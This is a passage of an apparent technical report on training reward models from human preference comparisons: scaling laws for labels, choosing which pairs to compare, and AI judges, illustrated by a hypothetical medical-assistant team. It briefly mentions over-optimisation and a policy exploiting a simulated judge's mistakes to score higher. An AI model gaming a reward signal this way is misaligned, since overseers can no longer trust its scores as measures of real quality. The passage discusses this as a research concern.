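Without shared features, every response needs its own score, so d is about as large as the number of responses. If 20,000 comparisons involve 40,000 different responses, each response appears only once, and any score for a new response is a guess.

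A pretrained language model supplies shared features, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text to represent differences in topic, tone and meaning. Zhu and colleagues assume that engineers remove the model's last layer, treat the output of the remaining layers as fixed features and use human judgements only to learn the weights on those features. In practice, engineers often adjust the whole network, so √(d/n) is only a guide.

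The relevant d can be much smaller than the number of features in the network, because sensible prompts and responses tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible features. Even if the network has thousands of features, the answers in the health team's pairs might differ in only 100 independent ways. The typical error with 20,000 comparisons would then be 0.14 points instead of 0.45.

Meta trained its reward models starting from its chat models for a related reason. If the chat model has learned facts that the reward model hasn't, the reward model may fail to detect made-up claims and so score them too highly.

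Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks needed only 700 comparisons because the utility being learned was simple. In most of these tasks, the true score was a linear formula of distances, positions and speeds. In the Atari games, the reward model took screen images as input, and it needed more labels.

### How much a policy can gain

The health team cares about predicted gaps because it wants the assistant to give better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much M comparisons can improve a policy, whatever method engineers use to learn from them.

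The answer also depends on KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained policy has moved from the policy it started as. Suppose a system writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The conventional figure for its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 for N = 100. If engineers limit the divergence to K, the attainable gain in average utility grows roughly in proportion to

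√(min(log M, K))

The limit is the smaller of log M and K. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't help if the policy has to stay very close to its starting point, nor does letting the policy move further when there are too few labels to tell which way it should go.

Aouad and colleagues derive this from a simplified selection problem with a huge pool of responses, whose utilities are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt with probability p. The team collects its M comparisons without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy then uses the comparison results to pick one of the prompt's candidates. The starting policy picks without using any information about utility, so the expected utility of its pick is just the average for the pool.

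The probability p represents how much judgements made for one prompt help with another. At p = 1, every judged response is a candidate for every prompt, while at p = 0.001 only one in a thousand is. An answer about headaches never suits a question about asthma, but a reward model can learn something from the first that applies to the second, so p is best read as a rough stand-in for how much carries over. The researchers call p stylised and don't estimate it.

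In this model, no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives the limits from K and M separately. K limits the gain because excellent responses are rare. Utilities under the starting policy follow a bell curve, so a policy with a higher average has to favour the upper tail, which thins out quickly. Raising the average by g standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least g²/2, which is 0.5 for 1σ, 2 for 2σ and 4.5 for 3σ. The gain therefore can't exceed σ√(2K).

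The limit from M comes from counting the judged responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about the rest, so picking an unjudged response gives average utility in expectation. On average, at most 2pM of the judged responses suit the prompt. Even if the team knew their utilities exactly, it could do no better than choose the best one. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an unjudged response.

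Simply comparing every pair of responses comes fairly close to the limit. With 20,000 comparisons, the team can cover all 19,900 pairs among 200 responses. If the judges make no mistakes and p = 1, the team can then always choose the best of the 200, which is on average 2.75σ above the mean, compared with a theoretical ceiling of 4.60σ. For a fixed p and very large values of M and K, the ceiling is at most √2 times the gain from this method. Noisy judges lower the gain but don't change how it grows. Choosing each pair based on earlier answers can do better. For example, a knockout tournament with error-free judges could find the best of 20,001 responses with 20,000 comparisons.

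### Ten times as many labels for the health team

Suppose the health team could afford 200,000 comparisons, for a further 180,000 dollars. If the limit on KL divergence is loose enough not to matter, the ceilings on its gain are as follows.

| Comparisons | Ceiling at p = 1 | Ceiling at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4.60σ | 2.73σ |
| 200,000 | 5.08σ | 3.46σ |

Ten times as many labels raise the ceiling on the assistant's gain by 10% if every judgement helps with every prompt, and by 27% if few do. The actual gain may be far below this ceiling and may grow faster or slower than it.

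The formula also suggests a rule for K. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). A tighter limit gives up improvements that the labels could support, while a looser one risks over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising but true utility stalls or falls. At p = 0.001, the two limits in the formula are equal at K = 3.7 with 20,000 comparisons and at K = 6.0 with 200,000, which correspond to choosing the best of about 110 and about 1,090 responses respectively. The team doesn't know p, so it shouldn't take these values literally. It can rely more on the difference between them, which implies that ten times as many labels justify raising K by about 2.3 at most.

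### Testing the square-root-log rule

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, which stands in for human judges so that the "true" utility is known. They took 1,000 prompts that people had given to chatbots, sampled 600 responses to each from a small language model, and used the gold model to judge 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

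For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and let the small reward model choose the best of N. They recorded the average gold score of the chosen responses at whichever N made it highest, and fitted the results to

gain = a + b√(log M)

This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gains when the gold model's labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96% when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. A second way of optimising against the scores gave similar results.

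The experiment clearly rules out fast growth. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The experiment doesn't settle the exact shape of the curve, because growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%. The difference between log M and the formula was not statistically significant for this model, but it was for the larger models with noise-free labels. Each fit had only ten points, and because it had two adjustable numbers, it tested the shape of the theoretical limit but not its height.

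The theory held up even though the gold scores didn't exactly follow the bell curve it assumes. Other conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers picked N by looking at the gold scores, which a real team can't do. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results don't show what would happen if a team spread its labels over many more prompts, with fewer comparisons for each. No people judged the responses, and the researchers list human preferences and full policy training as future work.

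### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, far more than anyone could afford to buy from hired judges. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on other datasets during training.

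| Test | What the reward model has to do | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject polished answers that are wrong, incomplete or off the subject | Fell as a power law at every model size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in subjects such as maths and coding | Fell on all tests for the 72-billion model, on some for the 7-billion model and on none for the smallest |
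| Subjective | Predict which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | Levelled off early or rose |

Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same proportion. If each doubling cut it by 5%, for example, ten doublings would leave about 60% of the original loss.

The researchers suspect that style explains part of the failure on subjective tests. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had more votes, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one did. With more data, it improved on the second group and relied less on length. Some judges like long answers, so a model that relies less on length may predict their choices less well.

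After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. One of those tests used labels from trained annotators, and the adjustment barely changed its results, so style can't be the whole explanation. The researchers leave the question open.

More labels may still help with subjective preferences despite their result, because the training data were StackExchange users' votes on forum answers, while the tests concerned other people's preferences between chatbot responses. Meta trained and tested on labels from its own judges and was still seeing gains with over a million comparisons. The source of the data mattered as much as the amount. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a model trained on StackExchange predicted chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for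 one trained on Reddit.

Training on forum votes first reduced the need for other labels. On a test of reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons scored 88.0% without the forum votes and 96.4% with them. With a different dataset of 800,000 comparisons, the votes raised the score only from 95.9% to 96.8%. Reasoning showed one of the larger improvements. On chatbot users' choices, the votes added 1.6 points with the small dataset and 0.6 with the large one.

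### How loss can fall while the gain barely rises

The steady power law and the square root of a logarithm are compatible because they describe different quantities. Loss measures how well a reward model predicts choices across all the pairs in a test. The gain measures how good the chosen responses are, which depends on how many excellent responses there are to choose from.

This limit applies even to perfect scores. Someone who always recognises the best response gains 2.51σ on average by choosing from 100 responses, 3.24σ from 1,000 and 3.85σ from 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

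Improving the scores also increases the gain in utility proportionally less than it reduces the error. Suppose utilities and scores both follow a bell curve, and more training data raise the correlation between them from 0.8 to 0.9. The share of the variation in utility that the scores fail to explain then falls by almost half, from 36% to 19%, but the average gain from choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses rises by only an eighth, from 2.01 to 2.26 standard deviations of utility.

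The loss can fall without changing any choice. If every judge prefers A to B and the predicted gap grows from 1 point to 2, the loss drops from 0.31 to 0.13, but the system chooses A in both cases.

Scores on tests built around errors can also improve a lot while average utility hardly changes. Suppose 1 in 200 of the health assistant's answers contains a wrong dose that lowers the answer's utility by 3 points. A reward model that learns to catch every such error could score far better on a test made up of them, but correcting them all would raise the assistant's average utility by only 0.015 points.

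## Choosing which responses to compare

How much the health team learns from 20,000 comparisons also depends on which pairs the judges see. Each comparison costs 1 dollar, but some pairs improve the reward model far more than others. The team can choose the pairs before it collects any judgements, by looking at the responses. It can also use each round of judgements to choose the next pairs, an approach called active selection.

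### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy as the share of test pairs it orders correctly. The model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in predicting the gap between the two responses is smaller than the true gap. If one response is 2 points better and the model is off by 1.5, it still picks the better response, but the same error can reverse the order if the true gap is 0.5. Accuracy therefore depends on the size of the true gaps and on how precisely the training comparisons determine the gaps among the test responses.

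Connectivity measures how well a set of training pairs can determine those gaps. Let f and g be any two reward models that engineers might fit, and write Δf and Δg for the gaps that they predict between two responses. Then

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of [average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training pairs] / [average variance of f − g among the test responses to a prompt]

If two models predict identical gaps on every training pair but different gaps on the test responses, the numerator is zero and no number of labels can tell the models apart. When connectivity is high, any two models that disagree about the test responses also disagree about the training pairs, so the labels can show which is wrong. When utility is a weighted sum of features, low connectivity means that some combination of features varies among the test responses but hardly differs within the training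 pairs.

In a small invented example, four responses each have their own score, and the team divides its comparisons evenly among the pairs it has chosen.

| Pairs compared | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0 |
| A with B, B with C, C with D | 0.78 |
| A with B, A with C, A with D | 1.33 |
| All six pairs | 2.67 |

Pukdee's team prove an upper limit on the average squared error in the gaps that is inversely proportional to connectivity. For the chain from A to D, it is 3.4 times as high as when all six pairs are compared, with the same total number of comparisons. The limit describes the worst case, and if the four responses are about equally good, the average squared error over the six gaps is only 1.7 times as high. The chain does worse because the gap between A and D is the sum of three estimated gaps, each with its own error.

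Their bound on accuracy combines the two factors. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C shrinks as labels accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the reward model. A pair with a gap of at least k can only go wrong if the error exceeds k, and errors that large must be rare if the average squared error is small. Suppose the limit on the average squared error is 0.04, and 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 1 point. Accuracy is then at least 90% − 4% = 86%.

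Bradley-Terry measures the gap in quality between two answers relative to how inconsistent the judges are. Clearer instructions or more careful judges therefore widen every measured gap, even though the team can't change how much better one answer is than another.

### Rejected responses that are too easy or too hard

Pukdee and colleagues tested connectivity in a simulation with 16 responses and a known utility between −1 and 1. They varied how often each response appeared as the loser of a pair. At one extreme, a response was about 3,000 times as likely to be the loser as one with a utility half a point lower, so nearly all the losers were among the best responses. At the other extreme, nearly all were among the worst. The winners were much the same responses, because the method multiplies each response's frequency among losers by e^utility to get its frequency among winners.

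Connectivity fell at both extremes, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. A reward model trained only on bad responses, or only on excellent ones, learns little about the rest. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, because the measure depends on the two reward models that are hardest to tell apart, and the true utility may be neither of them.

What a response is compared with also matters. Comparing it with an obviously bad one is a waste because almost everyone picks the same winner. Comparing it with an almost identical one is also a waste, because the judges' choices are close to random and the two responses differ in few features.

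In another simulation, the researchers multiplied all the utilities by a constant, which changes how consistently the judges choose. Choosing the losers to raise connectivity improved accuracy when the gaps between utilities were large, but didn't help when they were small.

### Pairs made by editing

The Bradley-Terry formula follows automatically if a team draws winners and losers independently, for example from a strong model and a weak one. Suppose A makes up a share w(A) of the winners and l(A) of the losers for a prompt. The odds that A beats B, when the two appear together, are then

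w(A) l(B) / (w(B) l(A))

Fitting the model recovers log(w(A)/l(A)) as A's score, up to a constant. A response that is three times as common among winners as among losers scores 1.1.

Editing breaks this independence, because the edited version depends on the draft. If a pharmacist corrects a draft and the engineers record the correction as the winner, every pair consists of a draft and its own revision. Editors can also make conflicting changes. One adds a warning to a short answer, another shortens a cautious answer, and a third softens a blunt one. If each edit counts as a win, the recorded preferences can form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

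Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry assumption. The fitted scores still converged to the best available approximation, but with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the assumption held.

The model can still be correct when the winner and loser are dependent, because other ways of drawing pairs can also satisfy it. So the health team can keep the pharmacist's 200 corrections, as long as ordinary comparisons link those answers to others.

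### A test on four datasets

To see whether connectivity predicts accuracy on real data, Pukdee's team trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They froze a language model and fitted only a linear layer on top. They tested all four reward models on the same set of responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Main content | Average margin in fitted scores | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
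|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness and safety | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Reddit answers | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but gave higher accuracy than both safety datasets, which fits its much higher connectivity to the test. UltraFeedback gave the highest accuracy despite having lower connectivity than SHP. The researchers attribute this to its larger margins, but it also had an advantage because the test came from the same dataset. Another reward model had relabelled the test pairs, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model, not with people. Four datasets are also too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity.

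Connectivity is useful in practice because it depends on the responses, not on which ones win. The health team could compute it for several candidate sets of pairs before paying for any labels, as long as it has a sample of the questions and answers on which the model will be used. The margins, by contrast, are known only after the judging.

### Disagreement within the model

Active selection needs a measure of what the current reward model has yet to learn, and a predicted 50% chance that response A beats response B is not enough. Suppose engineers fit an ensemble of reward models and use each to predict this chance. If every model predicts 0.5, the variance of the predictions is 0. The models all predict an even split among judges, so one more answer can't favour one model over another. If half the models predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is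 0.16, and the judge's answer will be strong evidence against one half of the ensemble.

Information theory leads to the same conclusion. The expected information about which version is right equals the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. This is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the second.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, find this disagreement without an ensemble. They fit a single reward model and measure how sharply its loss rises when they change the weights in its last layer. If a weight can change a lot without making the fit much worse, the data have not determined its value. They limit the calculation to the last layer, about 512 weights in their language model, so it needs little computation.

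They also mixed two aims, comparing options whose outcome was uncertain and comparing options that looked good, in 38 runs on a standard optimisation problem with two variables. An equal mix reached the best solution with fewer questions than either aim alone.

### Updating after every 64 labels

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, maths and other tasks. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

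1. Take 64 prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current policy.
2. For each prompt, calculate the variance of the predicted choice across 100 versions of the reward model, for all 120 possible pairs.
3. Send the pair with the largest variance to the judge.
4. Update the reward model with the 64 answers, then update the policy, and move on to new prompts.

The 100 versions share the large network that reads the text and differ only in small networks on top, called heads, which add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each head combines a network that learns with one whose random weights never change. The fixed network helps keep the heads' outputs different for responses unlike any that the judge has seen.

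One prompt was to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so a choice between them is informative.

Earlier online methods, which update the policy as labels arrive, tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. For a response Y and a rival, the training signal is

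p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted chance that Y wins and ε is a small positive number. A positive signal makes Y more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. If Y's chance is 0.6, the two responses get signals of +0.1 and −0.1 without the nudge. With ε at 0.02, for example, they get +0.12 and −0.08. One possible reason it works is that pushing a sampled response down moves its probability to text that nobody has scored, and the nudge weakens those pushes. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

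The full algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels and matched an offline method that used 200,000. The offline method collected every comparison on responses from the starting policy, fitted a reward model once and then trained the policy.

### What the tenfold saving includes

Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version without active selection. It sampled the same number of responses and updated just as often, but sent the judge a random pair from the 16. Comparing it with the full algorithm isolates the effect of selection almost completely. The full algorithm's heads also had a different design, but that design brought no improvement when the researchers tried it in the other methods. Both online versions did much better than offline training, and selection added a further gain. The tenfold figure combines the gains from online training and selection, and the researchers gave no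 separate multiple for either.

The online methods differed from the offline method in more than the timing of the labels. They trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline method used random pairs. They also trained it on an extra batch of unlabelled prompts in every round, and only they used the nudge. Some of the saving may therefore come from better policy training, which an offline team could copy.

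Another method retrained both models from scratch every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels it had not yet updated, so it was still the offline method. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a team would gain from five or ten updates within 20,000 labels.

A reward model made all the judgements in place of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and it chose between responses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. It was much larger than the policy, so its preferences were hard for the policy to learn. But its errors depended only on the gap between its own scores, so they didn't include the errors people make when they are tired, misread a long answer or find a strange pair confusing. The same model also scored the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have scored higher as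 a result.

The abstract also projects a thousandfold saving, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation from the formula

win rate = 1 − ½ (n/a)^−b

where n is the number of labels and the researchers fitted a and b separately for each method. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so the projection goes at least 5 times beyond the data for the new algorithm and 5,000 times beyond it for the offline method. For the saving to grow from 10 to 1,000, the exponent b has to stay about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm throughout. The formula also lets the win rate approach 100%, although a 9-billion-parameter model may stop improving well before that. The tenfold saving is a measurement, under simulated judging. The thousandfold saving is a guess about two curves.

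### Pairs with a large predicted gap

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tried different selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and used an ensemble to estimate each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Two of these rules are designed to find pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. DRTS draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, given the uncertainty of the estimates.

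An AI judge labelled the chosen pairs. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on them with DPO and tested it on maths, instruction-following, truthfulness and general chat. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and evaluated it on a standard test. The table shows the improvement over the untrained model, in points out of 100.

| Rule | Pair it picks | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model |
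|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong favourite and its most dangerous rival | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
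| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after judging every one | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion and a 0.6-billion model from one family, without judging | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs, hence the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

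The DeltaQwen result complicates the explanation. That rule assumes that the larger model's response is better and uses no judgements, yet it gave the best policy of all. Much of its lead came from the chat test, and it did worse with two other training algorithms. Still, the result suggests that part of the benefit of large gaps comes from showing a small policy how strong and weak models' writing differs, rather than from teaching it what the judge values. The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs was far worse than one trained on random pairs, as we would expect if those pairs carried little information about the judge.

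These gaps were also unusually easy to find because the 30 models differed so much in size, whereas sixteen answers from one health assistant would be much more alike. Finding high-quality responses was not enough either. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found them too, but paired them with others that were almost as good.

### Near-ties and a guarantee

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite, asking about pairs whose order is still in doubt. Let g be the estimated gap for a pair and D the margin of error around it. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

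D − |g|

Suppose the model estimates the gap between one pair of responses at 3 points, give or take 2, and the gap between another pair at 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. Methods that only reduce uncertainty select the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval runs from 1 to 5, so the better response is already clear. The second interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be better, and the rule selects that pair.

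In a simplified example, each of d pairs tests a different feature. The gap is 1 point for every pair except one, where it is a small number e. A method that keeps every interval equally narrow needs a number of labels proportional to d/e², because it treats every pair as if it were the hardest. The new rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/e². Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

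Zhao and Jun prove a more general guarantee for a second, more elaborate algorithm, which orders every pair in a fixed set correctly with high probability. The number of labels it needs depends on the actual gaps and features in the set, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any method needs. The main term in their guarantee exceeds this limit by at most a factor that depends on the largest gap, and that factor grows about thirtyfold as the largest gap rises from 1 point to 5.

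The guarantee shows how the number of labels needed scales, but it isn't useful for planning how many to collect. With 1,000 features, the algorithm's first stage alone would take more than a billion labels. The guarantee also requires every gap to be nonzero, because no number of answers can settle an exact tie. The researchers used a practical version of the algorithm, with a much shorter first stage, in their own experiment.

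They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, revealing existing labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, it consistently led to better predictions of held-out choices than five other methods, including random selection. They also used the fitted scores to pick the best of eight responses. Two other reward models, used as judges, favoured the simpler rule's picks on average, but some of the differences could have been due to chance.

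The two recommendations conflict because they serve different aims. A team must resolve near-ties to put every pair in the right order, but it can usually ignore them when training a policy, since choosing the worse of two nearly tied answers might lower the score by only 0.05 points. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than identify the best response, because a model that always finds the best of three may still confuse the other two, which matters if the policy rarely writes the best one.

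### When random choice does as well

Random choice does better against other methods than the headline savings suggest. In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did worse than random pairs on both measures. InfoMax did worse for the policy, and its lead of 1.9 points for the reward model was small enough that the researchers consider it noise. Random pairs also did much better with two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets. Cercola and colleagues point out that when Christiano's team picked clips by ensemble disagreement in 2017, they found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

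InfoMax resembles the variance rule that worked for Asghari and colleagues, so the setting matters as well as the rule. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy being trained generated the responses, and the labels improved a reward model that then scored many more of the policy's responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO trained the policy directly on other models' responses, so a pair chosen only for its uncertainty gave the policy little to imitate.

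A simulation by Zhao and Jun shows one way selection can go wrong. They made 60 pairs with large gaps, which differed from one another in many features, and 40 pairs with small gaps, which all depended on the same combination of features. Under the common rule of asking about the pair closest to an even split, the labels went to the 40 small-gap pairs. These labels gave a good estimate of that one combination, but left so much uncertainty about the others that far fewer pairs could be settled confidently than with random choice. Random choice at least covers the cases in proportion to how often they occur.

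### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

In the DeepMind experiment, the prompts arrived in random order, and only the choice of responses was active. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose the prompts. For each prompt, they sample several responses, use a reward model to predict the winner of every pair, and calculate how much its predictions vary across pairs. An ensemble's variance instead measures how much different models' predictions vary for the same pair.

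The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because almost every response gives the same answer. A question about hacking a computer scores high because the responses range from refusals to instructions. The researchers prove that the size of a DPO update for a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with very low variance can hardly change the policy. High variance doesn't guarantee that a prompt will improve the policy, since a large update can also make it worse.

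They report that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a better policy than training on the whole dataset. They describe the dataset's labels as human, but an AI judge produced them. The method also relies on an existing reward model. If that model doesn't distinguish a safe dose from a dangerous one, it will give the answers similar scores and the prompt will look uninformative, even though this is when the health team most needs a label.

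### What selection costs

Selected pairs may be harder to judge, as near-ties were in Hirota's robot study. If a selected pair takes the health team's judges three minutes instead of two, the budget buys 13,333 comparisons instead of 20,000. If accuracy also drops from 75% to 65%, each label carries about a third as much information about which response is better. Selection then has to make up for both losses. The DeepMind result doesn't account for the extra judging time, because a simulated judge doesn't slow down.

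Generating the candidates takes computing time. Sixteen responses for each of 20,000 labels make 320,000 responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used 30 per prompt, and Melikidze and colleagues say that their method saves annotation, not computation. Generating extra responses to save judgements is a good trade when a judgement costs a dollar and a short answer costs a fraction of a cent, but a poor one when an AI judgement costs nearly as little as a response.

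The resulting dataset also reflects the model that chose it. Pairs that were difficult for one reward model may be easy for its successor, and the next policy may produce very different responses. Reassuringly, the reward models in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* table benefited from pairs that other models had chosen. But actively chosen pairs make a bad test set, because they over-represent whatever was difficult for the model that chose them. Active selection also makes the usual margins of error unreliable, so the algorithm in Zhao and Jun's proof repeats every question from its main stage.

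Collecting labels in rounds also adds delay. If the models update after every 64 labels, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. Twenty judges working at the same time could finish a round in about eight minutes, so all the rounds would take about 42 hours if the models updated instantly. If the judges worked whenever they liked and each round took a day, the project would last most of a year.

Larger batches shorten the wait but can contain many near-duplicates, since pairs that are uncertain for the same reason all rank highly. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses measurements for their combined information. In a simple case, asking about one combination of features halves the uncertainty about it, so a second pair of the same kind is then less informative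 than one that tests something else. This calculation needs only the features of the responses, so a team can choose the whole batch before anyone answers and send it to many judges at once. In the paper's simulated control tasks, this method performed similarly to asking after every attempt and used far fewer comparisons.

### Savings in labels and slow growth in quality

A tenfold saving in labels is compatible with the finding by Aouad and colleagues that the attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. Slow growth makes large savings easier to achieve. In the health team's figures, ten times as many labels raised the upper limit on its gain by 10%. If quality grows that slowly, a method that gets 10% more improvement from the same labels can match another method that uses ten times as many. Choosing which responses to compare can achieve this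 even when the set of responses is fixed, as a knockout tournament does.

Aouad's team derived and tested the rule with responses from a fixed policy. In online collection, the policy improves between rounds and judges see answers that the first version would almost never have written, so the limit based on the number of labels may not hold. The limit based on KL divergence still holds regardless of how the labels are collected. Asghari and colleagues penalised distance from a moving average of recent policies instead of the original policy, so their policy could move further from the original.

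The two sets of results are hard to compare directly because one measures average utility and the other measures a win rate. If every prompt had the same gap, the win-rate formula would imply a gap that grows with log n, somewhat faster than the square root of log n. Those two growth rates were barely distinguishable in Aouad's experiments for the smallest reward model, and no one has yet run the DeepMind algorithm far enough to distinguish them.

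### Nine rounds for the health team

The health team could get much of the benefit of online collection without 313 rounds. It could set aside 2,000 comparisons for testing and collect the other 18,000 in nine rounds of 2,000. Twenty judges would need a little over three hours for each round. Between rounds, the engineers would refit the reward model, update the assistant and sample new answers.

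In the first two rounds, the team could choose half of the pairs at random and half by ensemble disagreement, then train one reward model on each half. The test pairs should be random and include answers from the updated assistant. With 2,000 test pairs, each model's measured accuracy typically varies by about 1 point by chance, so a 3-point lead for active selection would justify continuing with it, but a half-point lead would not. The team should also time the judges, because a rule that picks better pairs can still improve the model less per hour of judging if those pairs take much longer to read.

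For doses, the choice of questions probably matters more than the choice of answers. Raising the share of questions about small children from 1% to 10% increases the number of comparisons on the subject from about 180 to 1,800 at no extra cost.

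## Replacing new human labels with AI judgements and existing data

Choosing better pairs makes each human judgement more informative. A team can also reduce the number of new human judgements it needs by having an AI judge label pairs, dividing the pairs between people and AI judges, or using existing judgements, such as votes on a forum. People still have to write the AI judge's instructions, supply examples, check its verdicts and label the test set.

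### Letting an AI judge label

Engineers start with a prompt that describes the task and the criteria for a good response, often with a few examples that people have judged. They add the user's question and a pair of responses, then ask a language model for a short reason and a verdict. Because the model may favour the first response, they randomise the order or, like Bansal's team, ask in both orders. They then fit the reward model to the verdicts as they would to human labels.

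Human judgement influences the result mainly through the criteria. A rubric splits these into items that a judge can check one by one. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor might write that the response should ask for the child's weight and state the maximum daily dose. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that AI judges told good responses from bad ones better with rubrics that people had written for the particular question than with general rubrics or no rubric. Language models tended to write generic rubrics. In the basic automatic version, which *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the AI judge writes four to seven checkable questions from the user's request alone, then uses them to compare the two responses.

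A good rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge applies it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that could partly predict AI judges' verdicts from the text of the rubrics alone. Some of this predictability may be harmless, since a demanding criterion is harder for any response to meet. More worryingly, the judges often kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed the response or the criterion. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) recommends fixing the interpretation of each criterion in advance, tying every score to evidence in the text and matching the scale to human scores. This approach improved agreement with people in most of the settings tested.

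Human checks of AI judges can also be too lenient. For *R2-Write* (2026), three experts reviewed AI judges' scores and reasoning for 100 writing cases and agreed with 90.3% of the evaluations on average. That figure may be too high, because it is easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach the same one independently.

### What a label costs

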